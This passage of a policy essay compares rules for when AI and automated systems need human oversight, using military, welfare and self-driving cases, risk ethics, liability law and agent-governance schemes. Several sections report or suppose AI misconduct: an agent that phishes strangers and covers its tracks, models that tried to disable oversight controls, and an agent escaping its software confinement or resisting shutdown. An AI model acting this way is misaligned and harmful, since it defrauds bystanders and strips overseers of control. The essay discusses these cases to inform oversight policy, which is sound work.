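|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Reviewer resists the error |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance on the machine |
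| Wrong | Right | Switches | Machine corrects the reviewer |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Good advice wasted |

When the reviewer and the machine agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have relied on the machine. Those cases still matter to the people affected, because both may be wrong. A full test should therefore compare the final decisions with those the machine and the reviewer would each have made alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, the reviewer who raised the number of wrong benefits decisions from 100 to 140 would fail, despite correcting half of the tool's errors.

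Testers usually have to plant errors, because real ones are too rare. To measure a catch rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points, they need about 62 errors. If the machine makes one error in 1,000 cases, they would have to wait for about 62,000 cases. Planting errors is faster but can overstate the catch rate, because reviewers may pay more attention if they know about the test or see errors more often than usual.

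Langer and colleagues also acknowledge that experiments are expensive, that a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Fairness has several competing definitions, so the testers may not agree on which decisions were errors. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the results are unclear. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the AI Act, went further and called for randomised trials of oversight for high-risk systems. It said that a system shouldn't be used in its current form if reviewers can't prevent its biases. The Act requires oversight but not such trials.

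### Patriot, Lavender and Minab

No army has published a trial of this kind for its targeting systems, so the debate relies heavily on cases that went wrong. The facts are clearest for the oldest of the three cases here.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. According to the board, the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

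The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot system misidentified it as a ballistic missile, and officers ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. The battery was in automatic mode and launched by itself. On this account, nobody decided to shoot down the F/A-18, whereas a human in the loop had decided to fire on the Tornado.

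The main facts about Lavender, the Israeli system, are in dispute. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that about 10% of the names were errors and that reviewers often spent around twenty seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about five working weeks, and a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 wrong names. The Israeli military said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

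Kahn and colleagues think the reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the errors to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Both explanations could be partly true. If commanders accept weaker evidence, even a careful reviewer who applies the standard correctly will approve more wrong names.

The most recent case is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. About 120 children died, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon's Maven system, which the company Palantir supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Kahn and colleagues, commanders used to wait hours or days for information that Maven brought them within minutes.

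The public still doesn't know what caused the strike. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose Claude models Maven reportedly used, said that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

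The competing explanations imply different remedies. If officers trusted a wrong recommendation that they could have checked, more time or better training might have saved the children. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who checked the target against the same file would have found nothing wrong. Someone would have needed a recent photograph or another independent source to find the error.

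### The errors nobody counts

A crew decided to fire at the Tornado. The Israeli military and its critics both say people reviewed Lavender's output, though they disagree about how carefully. If Amodei's description applies to Minab, a person approved that target too. The one shooting in which the machine apparently fired by itself killed one pilot, while far more people died in Minab. In these cases, greater autonomy did not go with greater harm.

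This doesn't show that the officers were useless, because people know about these cases only because they ended in disaster, and armies rarely publish the targets that someone rejected. If two armies each bombed 20 wrong buildings, their records would look the same to the public even if officers had stopped five other mistaken strikes in one army and 500 in the other. The Senate committee's proposal to make the Pentagon collect data on near misses could help fill this gap if it included rejected targets.

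Human involvement does not always reduce harm, because people can overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A person with good information and full authority can still make a bad decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated an approaching enemy, as did his snipers and machine-gun team, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two American soldiers. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat, because software matches patterns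 and can't judge what a child crouching by a road is doing. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less for them to misidentify.

### Who takes the blame

When review fails, the reviewer may be blamed for an accident that someone else could have prevented more easily. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

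Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes and, according to The Parliament Magazine, warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

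The driver was partly to blame, since she had been streaming a television programme. But people predictably lose focus when they watch a machine that almost always works, and Uber had designed a job that required constant attention. Punishing the driver might make others more careful, but it wouldn't improve the software or the warning.

Officials can be blamed for a bad outcome even when they haven't been careless. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software. If they overrule it and a child dies, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that too. This arrangement does not benefit the people the software assesses.

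Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, use a related military term, "nominal human control", for cases in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, and that person lacks the time, understanding or power to affect what the system does. A third-party test can miss this as easily as an autonomy test if it requires a reviewer whenever people are at risk, regardless of what the reviewer can do.

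### Conditions for useful review

Reviewers need enough time to find an error and stop its consequences. The Patriot crew had a minute, which was enough to fire but not to investigate. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that AI is shortening the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But more time doesn't help if reviewers spend it rereading the machine's stated reasons.

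Reviewers also need information that the machine didn't supply. Boardman and McNeish distinguish between understanding the situation and understanding the system. An officer needs to know what a building is used for now, but also how old the system's data are and where the system tends to fail. Htin suggests that judges write down their own reasoning before they see a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers practise on cases where the machine is known to be wrong.

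An "override" button alone doesn't give someone authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against penalising people for overrides by judging them on how many cases they process. A clerk who must close 60 files a day will hesitate to reopen one. In interviews after the hiring experiment, participants told Gaudeul and colleagues that they saw themselves as representing their employer and wouldn't challenge its guidelines. If those guidelines cause the discrimination, authority to overrule the AI doesn't help the applicant. Participants also wanted clearer advice on when to overrule the AI.

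Workload determines whether the other conditions last beyond the first hour. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers who shared the work equally and never slept could spend at most 29 minutes on each target. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps has used Maven with twenty people to match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is much more efficient, but it leaves a hundredth as many people who might notice a mistake.

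Having too little to do is also a problem for overseers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that people overseeing very accurate systems can feel useless. Their attention is then likely to be worst when a rare error occurs. Planting occasional test errors could keep them alert and measure their performance.

Some systems can't meet these conditions because they act too fast, lose their radio link or outnumber the people available to watch them. Boardman and McNeish argue that people then have to set the limits in advance, including when the machine must abort.

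## Arguments for and against putting third parties first

Because good reviewers are scarce, governments and companies have to choose which systems get human attention. The case for starting with the systems that endanger third parties has four steps:

1. The people who use a machine can accept its risks. Outsiders can't, because nobody asks them.
2. Users who suffer from a bad product can switch to another, which puts pressure on the seller. Outsiders can't apply that pressure, so the price of the product leaves out their losses.
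3. Human oversight exists to prevent harm.
4. The trigger for oversight should therefore be the harm a machine could do to outsiders. Autonomy is only a rough sign of that harm.

The third step alone would support counting harm to everyone, including users. The reasons for singling out third parties are consent and prices. If those reasons don't hold for some group of users, that group should count alongside third parties.

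### Consent and exposure to risk

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, presumes that people have a moral right not to have others put their health or property at risk, then considers several rules for what could override it. One rule would allow any risk that brings a greater benefit to somebody, but it would let a factory poison its neighbours if the rest of the country gained enough. Another would require each risk to benefit the person who bears it. That would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive. Requiring everyone's actual consent would also lead to deadlock, since anyone could veto a neighbour's car or coal fire.

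Hansson concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Residents of a town might accept delivery robots on this basis if everyone could order from them and the company paid for injuries. The company would have a weaker case if its robots delivered only to a rich district but drove through a poor one to get there. On this view, bystanders can't veto a risk, but the operator owes them a justification, which can include effective oversight.

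A right of this kind could also justify regulation. The philosopher Ryan Doody, writing about pandemic lockdowns, describes the view that if citizens have a right against significant risks of grievous harm, the state may use force to stop others from imposing them. It is less clear which right someone violates by imposing a risk on others that ends up hurting nobody, a question Smith discusses in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. The case for oversight rules depends on some answer to this question, because the rules restrict operators before any accident happens.

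Accident law has a related idea of fairness. Fletcher (1986) explains his theory that people should be liable for an injury only if it results from a "nonreciprocal" risk that they had no excuse for imposing. A drone operator endangers people in their gardens who do nothing to endanger the operator, whereas two motorists endanger each other about equally. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that this theory has also led to calls for strict liability for AI, under which victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

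Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the theory and argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. These considerations usually favour bystanders too, but not always. Someone who climbs a fence into a drone test site could easily have avoided the danger, while some users couldn't have avoided it at all.

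The line between users and outsiders is less clear than the argument from consent requires. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi warns that people who deploy AI agents often don't understand the security implications. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, cite teenage suicides among the most serious results of trusting AI blindly. A strict third-party test would exclude the danger to a thirteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot, or to a person with dementia who uses a companion robot that a care home chose, because both are users.

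People can also consent to a risk because they have little choice. A job applicant who must agree to an automated interview or withdraw hasn't accepted its risks the way a hobby pilot accepts the risks of flying. The same doubt applies to the higher risk that the American launch rule allows for workers, who may not feel free to refuse if they need the wages. *Ethical problems in radiation protection* (2001), from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, urges more caution about radiation limits that are more lenient for workers than for the public.

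The consent argument therefore supports protecting people who have no real choice, including most third parties and some users. Lawmakers could add children and dependent users to the protected group without investigating what every adult user understood. This change is compatible with replacement, priority and either-or, because it affects whose harm counts and leaves the role of autonomy the same.

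### Losses that nobody pays for

Economists call losses that fall on outsiders externalities. Pigou described the problem a century ago in *The Economics of Welfare*. When one person provides a paid service to another, the service can harm other people, who have no way to enforce compensation. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on staff who check an AI agent's emails, and the checks save strangers $3 million a year in fraud losses. Customers get the same service with or without the checks. The company gains $1 million a year by dropping the checks, but society loses $2 million.

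In *The case for AI liability*, the legal scholar Weil (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Unlike users, outsiders have no market leverage over the company. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of models that make hacking easier, where the costs fall mainly on the victims of attacks rather than the developer or its customers.

However, users and third parties differ in degree. Weil accepts that competition protects users poorly when harm is hard to detect or switching is expensive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, discusses harms that companies pass on to users as well as the wider community.

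The classic objection to putting the victim first comes from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm is reciprocal, because stopping A from harming B harms A. In his example, cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher must pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so he will make the same choice, and the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

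Coase's result assumes that bargaining costs nothing, and he stresses that this is unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Two neighbours can manage this, but a pedestrian can't negotiate with every company whose robots might pass by, and nobody can bargain in advance with an unknown agent that might send them a fraudulent email. Where bargaining is impossible, the legal rule affects how much harm occurs.

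Coase's cattle example still helps in deciding what the duty should be. Four steers destroy $10 of crops a year, but a fence to keep them out costs $9. Similarly, keeping people out of a robot's path may cost less than paying someone to watch the robot.

The economic argument also has a gap, because it justifies some remedy for externalities, but not necessarily human oversight. A tax or a duty to compensate victims would also make companies take strangers' losses into account. Weil generally prefers liability to detailed rules because companies know more than regulators about how to make their systems safe.

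But liability has limits, as Weil's *The limits of liability* (2024) explains. A developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Courts could punish the developer heavily for smaller, related accidents, but that works only if those accidents happen before the catastrophe. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political than financial pressure. The economic case for oversight in advance is therefore strongest for systems that could kill very large numbers of people and for government uses such as targeting software.

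### Who estimates the harm?

If oversight exists to prevent harm, it makes sense to focus it on the machines that could cause the most harm. Autonomy is an incomplete guide to potential harm because it doesn't measure how many people an error could hurt.

A problem with putting third parties first is that whoever estimates the harm to them may want a low figure. A firm that rents out an AI sales agent could count the 50 businesses that use it and leave out the two million people it emails. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that society relies heavily on the leading AI developers to discover and understand the risks of their own models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that the developers do this properly.

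Companies can manipulate an autonomy test too, for example by adding a nominal human approver. Regulators can make harm estimates harder to manipulate by supplying the figures themselves, as drone authorities do with population maps and standard tables. An AI regulator could assume that an agent may affect everyone it can contact unless the company shows otherwise. This would overstate the risk from many harmless agents, but the company would be well placed to correct the estimate.

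Replacement and priority are workable with default figures like these. Without them, the either-or rule is safer, because a company would have to disguise both the danger and the autonomy of its system to avoid oversight.

### Systems that choose their own means

The strongest practical reason to keep autonomy as a trigger for human oversight is that nobody may know in advance whom a system will affect. A drone operator can look up how many people live below a route, but someone who gives an AI agent a goal may have no comparable information. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks. The victims are strangers rather than the customers the user expected to deal with. A regulator couldn't have listed them beforehand, but it could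 have established that the agent was free to choose its own methods.

One reply is to measure what the agent can reach. An agent with an email account, a payment card and open internet access can affect almost anyone. An agent that can only sort one photographer's holiday pictures can't defraud a stranger, whatever methods it uses. The regulator only has to notice that an agent can message people outside the company, and doesn't have to predict phishing. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues similarly that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because an autonomous agent caused harm through a new or obscure chain of events.

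A sensible estimate of the risk to bystanders has to consider an agent's autonomy as well as its reach. Suppose two agents have identical email accounts. One sends only messages that a person has read and approved, while the other sends whatever it predicts will make money. Both can reach the same people, but the second is more likely to hurt them.

Replacing autonomy with risk to bystanders as the test for oversight is defensible only in a weaker form, in which autonomy no longer triggers oversight but still counts as evidence of danger. Considering bystanders first and autonomy second fits the problem better, because the agent's ability to affect third parties can determine whether oversight is required, and its freedom to choose methods can determine how strict that oversight should be. Requiring oversight when either risk or autonomy is high enough also works, but a low autonomy threshold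 would include low-risk agents, such as one that sorts holiday photos.

### Many copies, one failure

Software also differs from human workers because a company can run thousands of identical copies of it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, there will be one a day on average, and more than five on only about one day in 1,700. A team that can deal with five errors a day will catch nearly all of them.

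Suppose instead that a shared fault makes every copy fail on one day in 1,000. The average is still one error a day, but on that day the team deals with five errors and misses 995.

Hansson explains why averages are misleading in such cases. If a seat-belt law is expected to reduce a region's annual road deaths from 400 to 300, it will probably save about 100 people a year, because many separate accidents average out. Rare disasters don't, and some, such as a nuclear war, are so large that they wouldn't average out even if people used averages for every decision they ever made.

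Those who would base oversight requirements on autonomy can argue that human approval makes shared failures less likely, since 1,000 clerks are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same morning. But shared failures come from many decisions relying on the same system, not from autonomy. If all 1,000 clerks rely on the same faulty score, many may make the same mistake even though each formally makes the decision. An experimental robot can be highly autonomous and have no copies to fail with it.

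A better response is to count everyone that all the copies could affect at once. If each of 1,000 delivery robots passes 50 people an hour, a shared failure could affect up to 50,000 people rather than 50. Replacement remains defensible if regulators measure risk this way and set separate limits on disasters, as the rocket rules do. Priority allows extra duties when the copies act without approval, such as updating them in stages or being able to stop them without relying on the same network. Either-or adds little, because its autonomy trigger would cover the lone robot but miss the clerks' shared score.

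### Loss of control and the case against full autonomy

A system that escapes human control could hurt anyone, so asking in advance who is exposed seems pointless. Two position papers from 2025 argue, partly for this reason, that nobody should build or run fully autonomous AI, although they define full autonomy differently.

Adewumi and colleagues use a three-level scale. A level 1 system pursues objectives that people set, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its surroundings, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They define fully autonomous AI as level 3 AI "without responsible human oversight". Their position therefore amounts to an autonomy trigger, under which people must oversee any system that can set its own goals. They leave it to developers and others to decide what the oversight should involve in each case.

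Their main fear is that a system will replace the goal it was given with one dangerous to humanity. They cite experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. But their own examples suggest that the level of autonomy isn't the most important factor, since they think weapons at level 2 could be an existential threat if nobody oversees them properly.

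They also point to OECD figures on AI incidents in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to more than 600 after February 2023. The rise came soon after the release of ChatGPT, which at the time did little more than answer questions. Wider use and more press coverage are more likely explanations than greater autonomy.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort AI systems into five levels by how much of a computer program the AI controls. At the first level, the AI produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second it chooses between paths in the program, at the third it chooses tools and what to do with them, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth it writes and runs new code, which they call full autonomy. They oppose full autonomy because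 such an agent could override the limits people set, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" judges how greater autonomy affects each of 14 values. It concludes that safety, privacy and security get worse, while efficiency and helpfulness could improve, and it finds no clear benefit from full autonomy. These judgments draw on earlier research and product descriptions, not on accident rates at each level of autonomy. They also don't separate harm to users from harm to outsiders. In one example, an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, which hurts the user. In another, an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details without the consent of the people involved, who may include the user's friends.

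The definition is also a poor guide to danger. Read literally, it assigns the top level to a coding assistant that writes and runs small programs on an isolated computer, and a lower level to an agent that moves millions of dollars with a fixed set of banking tools.

Mitchell and colleagues end with the example of a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human judgment but a weak one for using autonomy to decide when oversight is required, because the computers only gave a warning and people still had to decide whether to launch. A rule based on danger to the public would have covered these computers, but one based on autonomy might not have.

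Supporters of a third-party test can reply that if a system endangers everyone, exposure is as high as it can be. Drone rules don't need the names of the people on the ground, and a rule about escaped AI wouldn't need them either. The probability of harm is harder to establish. If the yearly chance that a system kills all 8 billion people is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, but at one in a billion it is eight. No accident record can show which probability is closer, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess.

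Containment is also less certain for a capable agent. Walls keep a warehouse robot away from the public because it can't look for a way out, but a capable agent might find a flaw in the software that confines it. Its owner should have to show that the barriers would hold against that particular agent before claiming that nobody is exposed.

Making companies pay for damage afterwards is not enough. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) uses an economic model to show that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage excessive autonomy, but liability can't bring about the ideal amount of research into preventing extreme harm. In another version of the paper, Chen adds that regulation can do better.

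The replacement rule is the least suited to dealing with loss of control because it depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. The priority rule can still work if regulators treat the ability to evade control as a danger to the public, much as Anthropic's sabotage threshold does. The either-or rule is the best suited because it allows regulators to require oversight before anyone agrees on the odds. But its threshold for autonomy would have to be high, perhaps the ability to set goals or resist being switched off, to avoid covering millions of harmless programs.

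### Who answers for the harm?

Some people value oversight both because it prevents harm and because it makes someone answerable for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers couldn't predict this choice and may have warned that it could make bad ones. The commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Philosophers call a case like this, where nobody can be held responsible, a responsibility gap. Sparrow argued that fighting a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for such deaths, so using the weapon is wrong if nobody can.

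Civilian victims face a similar problem in court because, as *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) notes, it is difficult to link damage to anything a person did or failed to do when a system works without human involvement. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that compares AI agents with older non-human legal persons, such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents act without legal status, and sometimes with no identifiable person responsible.

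Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should judge AI programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them to those standards. The law sometimes asks what a person intended, partly to protect human freedom. For example, American public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, because otherwise people might be afraid to speak. AI programs have no such freedom to protect, so this reason for considering intent doesn't apply to them.

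In their proposal, a company that uses an AI agent would be liable for it much as an employer is liable for an employee. People could also be liable for training or supervising a program badly, or for hosting one that creates foreseeable risks for users or third parties. Replacing a human worker with an AI agent shouldn't lower the standard of care, so a company that used AI to do the work of a trustee would still owe its clients the highest standard.

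Ayres and Balkin's main example is a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to test the system and filter out such claims. A user who published the claims without checking them could also be liable.

This proposal is about liability, so it doesn't cover when a person must approve or watch what a machine does. But it supports the idea behind a third-party test, because people's duties would depend on the risks they create for others, including by deciding to use AI. It would also protect users, which a strict third-party test wouldn't.

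A standard of reasonable care could still leave some victims without compensation. Weil expects courts to ask only whether a developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system. The victims of the phishing agent might be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped it. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that he helped design, would make the developer liable if the agent did something that would be a civil wrong for a human, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

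Lawmakers could also name the responsible party in advance. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that rules for robots borrow from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which provides for an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity". Schiavi, in Undark, wants every agent to have a publicly named human owner who sets its limits, can always switch it off and remains answerable if it exceeds those limits. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can attribute an agent's conduct to people without making the agent a legal person. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses another option, a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault.

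These measures mainly fill a gap in legal liability, not the gap in moral responsibility that Sparrow describes. A company can pay compensation for a death that nobody deserves blame for, and an owner who couldn't have prevented it may take the blame as another moral crumple zone. But human activity also causes deaths that are nobody's fault, and most people don't conclude that the activity was wrong. They are more likely to ask whether someone took proper care and whether the victims got help.

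A responsibility gap also matters only when someone has suffered a wrong. If a warehouse robot crushes its owner's stock, nobody else needs an explanation. The argument therefore supports oversight of machines that are both autonomous and dangerous to others. Priority fits this conclusion because it requires oversight when a machine endangers others and, as autonomy rises, also requires the operator to name someone who has the power to stop the machine and will answer for it. Replacement would omit the duty to name someone, and either-or would require oversight of more machines than the argument justifies.

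### The claim to a human decision

The remaining argument for an autonomy trigger is that human dignity requires a person to make certain decisions, even if machines made fewer mistakes than people and someone always answered for them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report that decisions about life and death may require compassion and intuition, which robots lack. Adewumi and colleagues cite a later work in which he extended the demand for meaningful human control from weapons to AI in general. The ICRC also relies partly on such ethical objections in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, even in a desert with no bystanders.

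The same reasoning can apply to a prison sentence or a refused benefit. The person affected may want someone to listen, understand what the decision means for their life and make an exception if the rules would lead to a cruel result. An accurate program can get the right answer without doing any of this.

Respecting that wish can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and a program would wrongly refuse 2% of them while officials would wrongly refuse 5%. Using officials would deny 300 more people money they are owed. Those people might reasonably think that a correct decision would have respected them more. A rushed official may not offer much dignity either, as with the recruiter who spends 0.6 seconds on each applicant. In war, an artillery shell is as incapable of compassion as a drone, though a defender of the argument can answer that a person decided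 to fire the shell at those soldiers.

One compromise for benefits is to let the program make the first decision and let anyone it refuses ask an official to reconsider. If officials corrected half of its 200 wrongful refusals and made no new mistakes, only 100 people would be wrongly refused, and everyone would have had the chance of a human decision. A weapon's target can't appeal, so the dignity argument is stronger for decisions to kill than for decisions about benefits.

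Replacement and priority can't accommodate this argument if they count only errors and injuries, because neither requires human involvement once a program is accurate enough to fall below the risk threshold. Lawmakers could treat a decision by a machine as a harm in itself, but that assumes the point in dispute. Either-or can accommodate the argument, although its autonomy trigger is broader than necessary, since it also covers a robot choosing between shelves, which isn't deciding anything about a person.

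A narrower rule would require a human decision, or at least the right to appeal to a human, when a machine alone makes a serious decision about someone. Article 22 of the GDPR already works roughly like this. Such a rule would not protect bystanders, because a vehicle that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect hasn't made a decision about that person. Lawmakers could combine this rule with the priority version.

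## Applying the two tests to AI agents

AI agents are hard to classify under either test. An agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. The people it could harm change with the task, and the same agent may tidy its owner's files and write to strangers on the same day. Its autonomy can change just as quickly, because the owner can often turn off its requests for permission with one click.

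### Levels, limits and liability

Several schemes for governing agents use the scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the role they leave to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Planning and decisions, with the agent helping on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | A share of the work, and the power to take over at any time |
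| 3 | Consultant | Advice and preferences, while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Passwords, obstacles and sign-off on important actions |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off-switch |

An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice. In the paper's main example, the same agent uses the same tools at each level to research the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent chooses the sources and the analysis, and stops only when it needs something like a password or a decision on the report's format.

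Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays within that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, so the developer would have to renew it after adding, for example, a tool that can change a database.

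A buyer could learn from a certificate how much the agent involves its user, but not whom the agent could hurt. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do what the level 5 agent does alone. Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so software could give a level 4 agent all its approvals. The proposed test could also rate a bad agent as less autonomous than a good one, even if the bad agent never asks for help. Testers would start with no user involvement and add more until the agent succeeded at its tasks, and the bad agent would fail the first round.

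Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. The limit is meant to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, which nobody can safely test for in the real world. Designers can exclude obviously dangerous actions from those an agent can take, but thousands of individually harmless actions could still add up to a disaster. Developers would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. If experience showed that sequences of 99 actions carried very little risk, the regulator could allow 100.

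That evidence would always be limited, because an agent with only ten possible actions can combine them into 10^20 sequences of 20 steps, and testers could try only a tiny fraction of them. Osogami also accepts that length isn't a direct proxy for risk. An agent that reads 500 web pages would exceed a limit of 100 steps, but an agent that empties a stranger's bank account in three steps wouldn't. One of the paper's suggestions is to count only actions with real effects on the agent's surroundings, such as dealings with people or machines. This would reduce the problem and bring the limit closer to a third-party test.

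Autonomy could also help determine who is liable after an accident. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, uses Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as its model. The Act protects the person in a self-driving car from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. On the brief's five-level scale, users would generally be liable for agents at levels 1 to 3. More of the liability would shift to developers at levels 4 and 5, where users have less control.

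Interface prefers autonomy to a list of high-risk uses because a general-purpose agent can move between many uses. But it warns that users who expect to escape liability may release very autonomous agents carelessly. The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because Britain requires self-driving cars to be authorised before they go on the road, and agents need no such approval. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) compares part of the authorisation process to a driving test. But driving is a single activity, and one test would be much harder to write for an agent that can do bookkeeping, customer service and many other tasks. If an agent defrauds someone, its autonomy level would affect whom the victim should sue. The level would help prevent the fraud only if the threat of liability made developers build better controls, as Interface hopes.

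### Rules based on consequences

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents. The principle on human oversight is that people should make decisions at set points, since they can't approve every step of a long task. These points depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and companies can relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's own guidance lists high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour and a limit set by the user as the four reasons for an agent to stop and ask, but doesn't list a high level of autonomy.

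Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also match the form of oversight to the risk. They want a person in the loop when software selects patients for a clinical trial, but accept a person on the loop when it processes reports of non-serious side effects.

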